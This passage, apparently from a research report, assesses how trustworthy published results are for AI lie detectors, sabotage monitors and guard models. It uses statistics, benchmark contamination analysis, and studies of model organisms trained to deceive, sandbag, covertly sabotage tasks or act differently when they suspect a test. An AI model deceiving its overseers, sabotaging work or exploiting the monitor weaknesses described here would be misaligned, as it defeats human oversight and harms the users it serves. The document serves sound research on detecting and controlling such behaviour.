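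Iris was also less saturated than its AUROC suggests. On balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers left unflagged, the judge scored 0.821, and EleutherAI's black-box method raised this to 0.901. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on one set of 139 lies but caught none of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers. A benchmark that is saturated on AUROC may still leave plenty of room for improvement at the false alarm rates an operator can tolerate.

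### How small a lead a test can resolve

The random error of an AUROC depends on its value *A* and on the numbers of bad cases *m* and harmless cases *n*. A standard approximation for its variance is

[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*A*/(2 − *A*) − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(2*A*²/(1 + *A*) − *A*²)] / (*mn*).

For an AUROC of 0.97 measured on 200 lies and 200 honest answers, the variance is about 0.000076 and the standard error, its square root, is about 0.009.

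Two detectors tested on the same answers share some of that error. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the standard error of the gap between them is 0.009 × √(2(1 − ρ)). With ρ at 0.5, the standard error is again 0.009, so a gap smaller than about 0.017, such as the one between detectors at 0.965 and 0.975, could easily be chance. Narrowing the uncertainty to plus or minus 0.005 would take about 2,300 lies and as many honest answers.

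The leaderboard averaged six sets of answers, one for each combination of validation set and model family. For a detector like EleutherAI's final white-box entry, the standard error of that average is about 0.005. On the last day, the team SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI in both tracks after a rapid series of small improvements. Its white-box score was roughly 0.97 against EleutherAI's 0.945, a gap too large to be sampling error. But EleutherAI observed that submissions whose scores differed by a few thousandths could perform very differently on unfamiliar kinds of deception, and it had stopped relying on the leaderboard to choose between its own methods, building a private collection of 28 datasets instead.

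Wrong labels lower the score that a perfect detector would get. If a share *e* of the answers labelled as lies are really honest, and the same share of those labelled as honest are really lies, a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 − *e*. With 3% of the labels wrong in each group, it would score 0.97, and a detector could score higher only by reproducing the labelling errors or by luck.

Errors on that scale are realistic. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that five agent benchmarks had marked as failures. Of these verdicts, 15.3% were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In most of these cases, the checking program had rejected a valid solution. In the rest, the task was impossible or the environment had broken. The error rate ranged from none in 24 runs on one benchmark to 21.7% on two others. These verdicts concern agents rather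 than detectors, but a team testing a monitor that detects failed tasks might well use them as labels.

### What happened on the hidden test sets

The final ranking used ten hidden sets. Al Zami and colleagues tested their own detectors on eight of them and recalculated the averages of the 30 published entries on those eight. The best white-box entry, which relied on the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript, averaged 0.868. The top validation score had been about 0.97, so whichever entry led on validation must have scored at least about 0.10 lower on these eight sets.

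Lucky scores from frequent resubmission can't explain much of that loss. If a team had picked the best of 1,000 equally good variants with independent errors and a standard error of 0.005, its validation score would be expected to exceed the true value by about 0.016. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a team learned from its scores what sort of lie the validation sets contained and adapted to it. But the main reason for the drop is probably that the hidden sets contained different kinds of lies.

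On the eight hidden sets, the best entry's AUROC ranged from 0.610 to 0.992. The 0.992 came from a model that concealed its knowledge of the user's gender, so part of the hidden test was close to saturation. The 0.610 came from transcripts of *Blood on the Clocktower*, a party game in which players bluff about their identities. On that set, one in 40 probes with randomly chosen weights would score above 0.625. Because every method was close to guessing there, the set is no better for ranking them than a saturated one.

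Al Zami and colleagues' own detectors ranked in a different order from one benchmark to another. They built one detector from the difference between a model's activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. A second version added a signal for whether the model knew the answer to a question. They compared both with an ordinary probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive statements. The table shows average AUROCs on Liars' Bench, a public collection of AI lies, and in the contest.

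| Detector | Liars' Bench, five datasets from a Llama model | Aletheia's Quest, eight hidden sets |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and knowledge combined | 0.906 | 0.657 |
| Role-play alone | 0.899 | 0.705 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.778 | 0.784 |

The order reversed in the contest, where the ordinary probe would have come fifth of the 30 entries and the combined detector sixteenth. The contest result is more trustworthy than the Liars' Bench result because Al Zami and colleagues fixed their procedure for the contest before looking at any test case, whereas they designed parts of the new detectors after seeing an earlier method fail on one of the Liars' Bench datasets.

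The two benchmarks also used different suspect models. Letting the detectors also read the suspect's written reasoning, which the researchers had planned as a secondary condition, raised the role-play detector from eleventh to third, with an AUROC of 0.799. The comparison with contestants is uncertain too. Many of the suspect models lied only because of small add-on sets of weights, and it isn't known whether the contest's software applied these when it recorded some of the activations. If it didn't, white-box contestants were at a disadvantage.

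### Guard models on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models in November 2025 on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new prompts that Young wrote for the study. Every model with a reported comparison did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the best on the published prompts, fell from 91.0% correct to 33.8%, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

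Contamination is an obvious possible explanation, because developers of guard models can easily train on published prompts. But Young acknowledges that his results can't prove it. The new prompts were of a harder kind, and he wrote them himself, with expectations about which would succeed. Memorisation alone could explain Qwen3Guard's fall only if the model had memorised about 85% of the harmful public prompts.

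The public set also had a larger share of harmless prompts, with 500 (38%) compared with 10 (7%) in the new set. A guard model that approves almost everything therefore gets a much higher score on the public set. The last two columns of the table correct for this by counting only harmful prompts. Young doesn't report these percentages, but they follow from his totals. They are ranges because the totals don't show how each model did on the ten harmless new prompts.

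| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
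| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

On harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard still fell by more than 50 points between the public set and the new prompts, so its drop is real. LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop disappears, because it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets.

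The change in the mix of prompts also reordered the ranking. Over all prompts, the rank correlation between the public and new results is only 0.1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rises to about 0.6 if we count only harmful prompts and take the middle of each range. The order on the new prompts is uncertain, because with 145 prompts each score has a margin of error of about eight points. The top three, at 51.0%, 49.7% and 46.9%, are effectively tied.

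Young concludes that the ability to handle new prompts should be the main measure of a guard model, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely. But a small drop in performance on new prompts is a poor criterion by itself, because a model that flagged prompts at random would not drop at all. The Granite model wrongly flagged 25.7% of harmless prompts, compared with at most 8.8% for Qwen3Guard. It was right on 49.9% of all harmful prompts and let 12.5% through, so on the other 37.6% it must have given no verdict that Young's software could read. Choosing fairly between the two models would require their detection rates on new prompts at the same false alarm rate.

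A better test for contamination would include a third set of prompts, newly written but as similar as possible to the public ones in style and difficulty. Worse performance on these than on the public prompts would suggest contamination or overfitting, and a further drop on the harder prompts would measure the effect of difficulty.

### Keeping test cases out of training data

Test items can get into training data without anyone intending it. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard*, a 2025 position paper, argues that researchers should treat test data as leaked once anybody has put it online or sent it over a network to a model. By that rule, a test set counts as leaked once an outsider has used it to test a company's monitor through its public interface. The paper favours contests, in which independent teams work on a new task at the same time and for a limited period.

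Dong and colleagues describe further ways that tests of agents can be contaminated. An agent with web access may find the answers during the test, and a company may reuse its evaluation logs as training data. A developer could easily train its own monitor on test data in this second way, for example by storing staged test transcripts alongside ordinary traffic and later training a new version on everything.

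Keeping the test set secret prevents most contamination, but outsiders then can't inspect the labels or rerun the test. A compromise is to publish each test set after its last use and write a new one.

### When a ranking can be trusted but the level can't

The best-known evidence that rankings can survive repeated use of a benchmark comes from image classifiers. By 2019, researchers had been reusing the same test images for about a decade, which should have been ideal for overfitting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on new images for two popular benchmarks, collected by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for one benchmark and 11 to 14 lower for the other. But the order of the classifiers stayed largely the same, and improvements on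 the old images came with even larger improvements on the new ones. Years of reuse had apparently done little harm, and the paper attributes the lower scores to the new images being slightly harder.

Facebook and its partners launched a deepfake detection challenge in December 2019, and 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models. According to Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions fewer insights after deepfake detection challenge*, some algorithms that did well on the public data did worse on the private data, and nobody knew why.

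Tests of image classifiers had advantages that tests of AI detectors often lack. The original test sets contained 10,000 and 50,000 images, so small differences were measurable and repeated testing revealed little about any single image. The new images also came from the same sources as the old ones. But in Aletheia's Quest the hidden sets contained other kinds of lies, and in Young's study both the difficulty and the mix of prompts changed. Rankings seem to hold when new cases are somewhat harder versions of the old ones, but not when they require a different skill.

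A developer can give some weight to a published ranking if the top detectors score well below the maximum and well above chance, the gaps between them are larger than the random error, and the benchmark's cases are similar in kind to the developer's own. The developer should also check that no detector is likely to have trained on the test items and that all of them had similar false alarm rates. A ranking that passes these checks is good enough for making a shortlist, even if every score is ten points too high.

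Confirming which of two detectors is better takes fewer new cases than measuring a detection rate precisely. Suppose two shortlisted detectors catch 160 and 140 of 200 new bad cases at the same false alarm rate, and disagree on 60 of them. The first detector leads by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.5 to 17.5, so the developer can be fairly confident that it is better on cases like these. If the developer also wants to drop human approval and the break-even detection rate is 80%, the same test is inconclusive, because the 95% interval for the better detector's rate is about 74% to 86%.

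## Whether the test cases represent real failures

A team can report every result, compare its detector with the best alternative and test it on cases that no detector has trained on, and its figure can still mislead. The test cases may differ from the failures that the detector is meant to catch. In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported miss rates from 0.2% to 23% for one monitor, depending on how testers had made the cases. (The section "How to discount a published figure" covers how to turn such a spread into an estimate.)

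This problem is worst for deception detectors. Nobody has a set of confirmed cases in which an AI system strategically deceived its developers, so researchers have to stage them. Even careful researchers can't be sure that what they have staged is strategic deception.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give somebody a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example, a researcher therefore needs to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do. The paper uses a practical definition of belief, in which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. This works fairly well for animals, because their motives are easy to guess and their actions then reveal their beliefs. A language model's motives are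 much less clear, and a chatbot that only writes text may never do anything that contradicts its words.

### When an apparent lie may not be one

A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice has probably learned a reflex triggered by the name, and a detector that catches this reflex may not catch a plan to deceive. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, who thought it needed the toilet, but it may have learned only that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical, since a dog with a strategy would change its behaviour.

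Role-play raises a different doubt, because a model that says something false in character may not be trying to deceive anyone. In one example from MASK, a public benchmark of honesty, the model is told to play a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. There has been an incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, which MASK would label dishonest. But the answer also described the agent's posture and tone of voice, as a short story would, so the model may have been writing fiction. The same objection applies to the bluffing game in the Aletheia's Quest contest.

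Researchers often establish what a model believes by asking a neutral question, and then count a contradictory answer under pressure as a lie. This assumes that the pressure didn't change the belief. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they had great difficulty getting the model to say otherwise. But after MASK prompts, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity. They conclude that the Qwen instruction may have changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its false answer was not a lie.

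Logs don't remove all of these doubts. In the earlier AgentDecept example, the log proves that the agent's report of deleting emails was false, but it doesn't show whether the agent was hiding a failure or had lost track of what it had done.

Doubtful labels can make a detector look better or worse than it is. Suppose a test contains 100 apparent lies, of which 80 are role-play and 20 are strategic deception, which is what the developer wants to catch (the numbers are invented). One detector flags 76 of the role-play cases and 8 of the strategic ones, so its published detection rate is 84%, but its rate on strategic deception is only 40%. Another flags none of the role-play cases and 18 of the strategic ones, so its published rate is 18%, but its rate on strategic deception is 90%.

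### Ways around the labelling problems

Smith and colleagues considered five workarounds and found each of them useful but insufficient.

- Researchers can look for known falsehoods, meaning any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. These are much easier to produce than strategic deception. But role-play and changes of belief make it just as hard to say what the model believes.
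- They can take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before answering. If the reasoning states an intention to mislead, the label is clear. But then every deceptive case in the test has the deception written out, so the test can't show whether a detector works when it isn't.
- They can build a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show the problem. They still have to check whether the training produced a belief or just a habit of saying certain things.
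- They can study misbehaviour that arises without staging, such as a coding agent cheating on its tests. Actions are better evidence of belief than words are, and Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this approach. But naturally occurring cases also have more possible explanations.
- They can train a detector on simple cases and hope that it works on harder ones. This might succeed, but nobody can confirm it without examples of the harder cases.

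Smith and colleagues object that nobody can currently show whether deception detectors work, which does not imply that they fail. A developer would want to know whether a detector works before, for example, pausing a deployment because it raised a flag.

Researchers can at least test transfer, which is how well a detector works on kinds of cases it was not trained or tuned on. If a detector trained on one kind of staged lie fails on another, its score on the first is poor evidence that it can detect real lies.

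### New types of lie

The negative result mentioned earlier comes from *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in August 2026. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. They typically asked a model a question neutrally, then asked it again under some pressure and looked for a contradiction. In one setting, for example, the researchers told a chess-playing model that it would be shut down if its rating rose too high. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidate lies, and this review changed about a quarter of the labels.

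In one study, researchers gave Gemma 3 models extra training to answer whether they had lied, using half of the study's lie types. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking a model without the extra training. Neither more training nor a more varied mixture of lies closed the gap. If the researchers had tested only on the lie types used in training, they would have reported an AUROC of 0.95.

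Detectors transferred between settings that looked alike. Training on one kind of claimed inability helped with deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned what each setting looked like, and that some of the labelled lies may have been reflexes or changes of belief.

Larger models often did better with no extra training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked about the transcripts. This may overstate its ability to detect lies, because the labels came from GPT-5, which agreed with a human annotator on only 53 of 65 examples. If a fifth of the labels in each group were wrong, a score well above 0.80 would mean that Qwen was making the same mistakes as GPT-5. The sample is small and the human annotator may have been wrong in some cases, so the disagreement is a reason to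 treat the score with caution but not to adjust it.

A smaller experiment suggests why transfer fails. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on deceptive role-play by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and tested it on three other kinds of deception. They also trained probes directly on examples of each of those three kinds. All values are AUROCs.

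| Test cases | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the same kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report to a manager | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The model's activations contained the information needed to detect all three, but the role-play probe had learned to detect something else. Yoo and Skapars recovered most of the lost performance by restricting the probe to a few patterns in the activations. They needed labelled examples of the new deception to choose those patterns, but a developer worried about an unfamiliar kind of deception has no such examples.

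### Lies that come from training

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared lies that a model tells because of its instructions with lies that result from training. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and, for most of them, found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. If the models weren't lying, earlier results from them, good or bad, are hard to interpret.

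The researchers therefore trained 13 model organisms of their own from two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. One of these treats the user as a woman. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it says no, although it writes in its reasoning that the user is female. To check that the training had produced more than a narrow response, the researchers set new tasks in which the user's gender mattered but the question didn't ask about it. The gender organisms behaved as intended in 60% of these cases for the older version of Qwen and 78% for the newer one.

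Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors. One was a language model that judged both the reasoning and the answer. Two were probes. The first was based on earlier work at Apollo Research, and the second, a new probe called Did-You-Lie, reads the tested model's activations while it answers a question about whether it lied. The fourth detector used the tested model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table shows median results for the three detectors that did not judge the reasoning. On both measures, 0.5 is chance.

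| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge that read the reasoning did much better on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had removed training examples whose reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief, so the test favoured a detector that reads reasoning. Cooney and colleagues point out that this problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a model is lying is itself a form of lie detection. A test that uses only verified lies will therefore leave out any that can't be verified.

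Besides training, a badly placed threshold contributed to the drop. The Apollo probe's AUROC on trained lies was 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to chance. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, so the bad threshold would account for roughly half of the fall from 0.85 to 0.52. Even with the best threshold, the probe wouldn't be very useful, because it would flag about a third of honest answers.

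The type of lie also mattered. When Cooney and colleagues used instructions instead of training to produce the lies about the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did little better than chance, so these two detectors apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie either way. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed version, so training seems to have caused its decline.

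In the same paper, Cooney and colleagues retested the original Apollo result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false alarm rate in 2025. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. The published figure was therefore much too high even before anyone changed the test cases.

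Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but could still be useful as one auditing tool among several. That is a case for adding a lie detector, but against relaxing another safeguard because of it.

### Harmless cases on the same subject

Unrepresentative harmless cases can mislead as much as unrepresentative bad ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) shows this for probes that detect harmful requests rather than deception. Schwarz trained probes for five models on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones. The probes had AUROCs between 0.996 and 0.999 on a broad test of other harmful and harmless requests.

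Schwarz then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same subject and similar wording, but only one asked for something harmful. For example, one might ask for help deploying a malicious program and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At their original thresholds, they still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

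Schwarz had set the thresholds to catch about 95% of harmful requests, with no limit on false alarms, so the false alarm rate was bound to rise on harder cases. But new thresholds, chosen on some of the pairs and tested on the others, still gave an average error rate of 23% to 33%. The harmful request scored higher than the other request in 83% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model. The scores therefore reflected harm to some extent, but they varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well.

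In all three models that Schwarz tried, training on the matched pairs restored the probes' ability to tell a harmful request from a harmless one on the same subject. The original training data hadn't required them to make this distinction. Classifiers that read only the words of the requests also did worse on the pairs. How much the probes' failure matters depends on the operator's traffic. A service for security analysts gets many more harmless questions about malicious software than a homework helper does.

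### Probes that worked on new cases

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), published in October by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a much more encouraging result. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, half of them containing a known falsehood. They avoided much of the labelling problem by using cases in which the transcript itself shows that a statement is false, such as when a tool returns one result and the assistant reports another. These labels don't depend on a particular model's beliefs, and the researchers estimate that only 0.74% of them are wrong.

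The researchers then ran the probes on agents carrying out computer tasks in two test environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Some agents also had secret instructions to do something harmful. In one case, a user asked an agent to repay friends for a holiday, and the agent's secret task was to send $5,000 to somebody else. After each step, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They filled in the answer as "yes" and then as "no", and compared each probe's scores for the two.

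The best probe's AUROC in SHADE-Arena was 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor given only the agent's actions. In BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was much wider at a 1% false alarm rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

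The labels in these tests are also more reliable than those in most lie-detection research, because a judge can see whether an agent worked on the secret task without knowing what the agent believed. A developer who wants to stop harmful actions may not care whether the agent was being strategic.

Other parts of the design probably favoured the probes. The agents were following instructions to sabotage, which they had processed before acting. The text monitors didn't see these instructions, but the probes read activations that could carry traces of them. A probe might therefore detect a secret instruction instead of sabotage.

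This explanation can account for only part of the probes' performance. In the published counts for the largest Qwen agent, the harmless cases were 11,021 steps by honest agents and 5,875 steps by instructed agents that had not yet begun the secret task. A probe that recognised only the instruction would score every sabotage step above the honest agents' steps but level with the instructed agents' harmless steps. Its AUROC would be (11,021 + ½ × 5,875) / 16,896, or about 0.83. The probes did far better than that, so they must have responded to something about the sabotage itself. But the tests don't measure how well they would work on an agent that had no such instruction.

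The comparison with text monitors also has weaknesses. Commercial models refused some monitoring requests, or their providers blocked them. For Claude Opus 5.5, this happened on about 5% of harmless steps. The researchers counted these refusals and blocks as flags, so Opus could not reach a 1% false alarm rate. At that rate, a monitor built on GPT-6.1 Sol flagged slightly more of the Kimi K3 agent's sabotage steps than any probe did.

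The best probe design also differed between agents. The design that caught 73.0% of sabotage steps on the largest Qwen agent caught 64.5% on Kimi K3 and 29.1% on Nemotron-3 Ultra, all in SHADE-Arena at a false alarm rate of 1% per step. The researchers set the thresholds on the same harmless steps they used for testing. Honest runs by the Qwen agent averaged about 31 steps, so if false alarms were independent, about 27% of honest runs would contain at least one.

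One of FAR.AI's tests used unstaged failures, the false answers that models developed in China sometimes give to politically sensitive questions. The probes separated these from truthful answers with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But the researchers kept only answers that a judge had rated clearly deceptive or clearly truthful. This excluded 81% to 92% of the answers, which were presumably harder to classify.

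### Why the two teams' results differ

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on seven of the UK AI Security Institute's model organisms, on which the institute's own probes had done badly. Comparing FAR.AI's AUROCs with the institute's balanced accuracies would exaggerate the difference, because balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold. The table therefore compares AUROCs for distinguishing lies about a hidden behaviour from honest answers to other questions.

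| Hidden behaviour | Did-You-Lie probe | FAR.AI probe |
|---|---|---|
| Four habits, such as inventing citations | about 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Treating the user as a man or a woman | about 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Deliberately failing at maths | about 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The FAR.AI probe did much better, except on maths. It reads six layers of the model and all the text in the final exchange, while the Did-You-Lie probe reads one layer at one point. The training data, the exact questions and the versions of Qwen also differed. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained simpler one-layer probes on their own data, the median AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The probe's design therefore explains at least about half the gap, and possibly all of it.

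The size and variety of FAR.AI's training set may matter less than they seem to. In SHADE-Arena, increasing the training set from 39,000 to 153,000 transcripts raised AUROC by 0.026 or less in 11 of 12 comparisons. When the number of transcripts was fixed at 15,000 or more, using more kinds of transcript made almost no difference. Similarly, Hopkins and colleagues found that a more varied mixture of lies didn't help their detectors.

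The size of the monitored model matters more. In SHADE-Arena, at a 1% false alarm rate, one probe design caught 14.0% of sabotage steps on a Qwen agent with 2 billion parameters and 74.7% on one with 27 billion. Cooney and colleagues likewise found, across 31 models, that instructed lies were easier to detect in more capable models. But size can't explain why the two teams got different results on the same model organisms.

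Both teams also kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden behaviour. In the comparison above, that reasoning was still in context when the FAR.AI probe read the model's activations. In another test, the researchers removed the reasoning and used honest denials of other hidden goals as the harmless cases. The median AUROC was then 0.91 across eight model organisms, including one that FAR.AI had trained, so the good result doesn't depend on visible reasoning.

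The result may not depend on the probe either. A much simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it answered truthfully, also had a median AUROC of 0.91. At a 2% false alarm rate, the probe caught a median 40% of lies and the simple method 39%. A detector with this accuracy could give an auditor a useful clue that a model has a hidden goal, but it would be a weak basis for concluding that a model has none.

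The labelling problem makes results on the model organism that deliberately fails at maths hard to interpret. The FAR.AI probe's AUROC on it was only 0.63 with the reasoning removed. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model didn't believe it had a hidden goal in that context, so its denials weren't really lies. A separate method for reading the model's internal state also did worst on this organism. When they put an example of the bad maths earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but the inventor of any lie detector could explain its misses the same way. An auditor searching for an unknown goal also wouldn't know which example to supply.

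FAR.AI's own model organism provides the clearest evidence that probes can detect more than suspicious wording. FAR.AI trained the model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. It has no such goal with free users, so the same denial is true when made to them. A text monitor that saw only the denials could not tell which were false. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers at a 2% false alarm rate, and flagged only 2% of the matching denials to free users.

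### What would settle the disagreement

The two teams could train both probe designs on both sets of training data, then test all four combinations on the same questions with thresholds fixed in advance. This would separate the effect of the design from that of the data. A third team could supply new model organisms and verify the models' beliefs from their actions rather than their written reasoning. The French translation task shows how this can work.

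Neither experiment would show how well the probes detect sabotage that nobody asked for. Measuring that requires real incidents, though perhaps not very many. Suppose a detector catches 75% of staged cases and a developer has records of 20 confirmed incidents from actual use. If the detector works equally well in use, it should catch about 15 of them. If its true rate in use is 40%, it should catch about 8. A detector with a true rate of 75% would catch 8 or fewer only about once in a thousand such tests. Twenty incidents are therefore enough to reveal a large drop in performance, provided that people found them without the detector's help. If the detector had found most of them, its measured detection rate would be too high.

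### Models that suspect a test

A model may also process staged cases as tests, which weakens them as evidence. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether various instructions looked like something they would see in real use. The larger and newer models mostly found the MASK scenarios much less plausible than instructions from real applications. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who wrote the instructions, it very often guessed an AI safety or machine learning researcher for MASK but seldom did so for the real instructions. Asking about plausibility may itself prompt suspicion, so these answers don't show how often a model would suspect a test without being asked.

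A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would in use, which would make failures look rarer than they are. Suspicion could also distort a detection rate. If the bad cases come from contrived scenarios and the harmless ones from ordinary traffic, a probe can separate them by responding to the contrivance, so it would do very well in the test but might catch nothing in use. Testers can guard against this by making the harmless cases equally contrived.

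Test cases that are equally contrived still don't show how well a detector works when a model believes the situation is real. In FAR.AI's sabotage tests, the agents' instructions said that they were helping to test safety systems. An agent sabotaging real work would have no such permission, so the signs of sabotage in its activations could be stronger or weaker. Testers can get some idea of this effect by varying how realistic the scenarios are and reporting the detection rate at each level. If the rate falls as the scenarios become more convincing, the overall rate probably overstates how well the detector would work in real use.

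## How to discount a published figure

A developer who suspects a published detection rate is too high still needs a number to plan with. They can use a discounted estimate, which is the published rate corrected for known sources of overstatement. Some corrections are small and follow from standard formulas. The correction for moving to a new setting is usually much larger and depends on a judgement about how similar the two settings are.

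Suppose a paper reports that a detector caught 95 of 100 bad cases at a 1% false alarm rate, and a developer wants to know what rate to expect on its own traffic. (The numbers are invented.)

### Chance, selection and labels

With 100 cases, a standard 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 89% to 98%. This interval accounts only for chance in which cases were included in the test. It would be enough if the researchers had built only one detector, labelled every case correctly and drawn the cases at random from the developer's own traffic.

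If the researchers instead tried ten equally good variants and reported the best, the published figure would be too high by an expected 3 percentage points or so, using the method in "Selective reporting and the rewards for publishing". The excess would be nearer 4 points if the variants' errors were independent and nearer 2 if the errors had a correlation of 0.75. Subtracting 3 points from 95% leaves 92%. If the researchers picked the best variant on separate data, the developer should subtract nothing.

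Label errors can push the figure either way. Suppose a share *e* of the cases labelled as bad are really harmless, and the detector flags a share *g* of those. If it flags a share *r* of everything labelled as bad, its detection rate on the truly bad cases is

(*r* − *eg*) / (1 − *e*).

This correction can raise the estimate. With *r* at 92% and *e* at 5%, the corrected rate is 97% if the detector flags only 1% of the mislabelled cases, and 92% if it flags all of them.

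Labelling bad cases as harmless can distort a published detection rate more than the opposite mistake. If the labellers marked ten bad cases as harmless and the detector missed all ten, a published rate of 92 out of 100 should be 92 out of 110, or 84%. This is quite plausible, because labellers and detectors can both miss a subtle case.

A developer seldom knows these error rates exactly. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which used imperfect detectors to estimate the share of web pages containing AI-generated text. They based their false alarm rates partly on pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text, and their detection rates on four collections of labelled text. They carried the uncertainty about both rates into the final estimate, which was about 24% of pages in August 2026. A developer can do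 the same with labels by asking experts to relabel a random sample and repeating the calculation across the range of error rates consistent with that sample.

### Predicting the rate in a new setting

Suppose the researchers also ran the detector in five settings they had not used to train or tune it, such as customer service chats and coding agents. At the same false alarm rate, it caught 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 60% of the bad cases. These results replace the 92% estimate and need no correction for selection, because the researchers chose their variant before running these tests.

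To predict the rate in a sixth setting:

1. Convert each rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The five rates become 2.944, 2.197, 1.735, 1.386 and 0.405.
2. Take the average, 1.734, and the standard deviation, 0.944. Converted back to a percentage, the average is 85%.
3. Calculate the one-sided 95% lower prediction bound, *x̄* − *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*k*), where *x̄* is the average, *s* the standard deviation and *k* the number of settings. The multiplier *t* is the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.132 for five settings.
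4. The result is 1.734 − 2.132 × 0.944 × 1.095 = −0.470. Converted back, this is about 38%.

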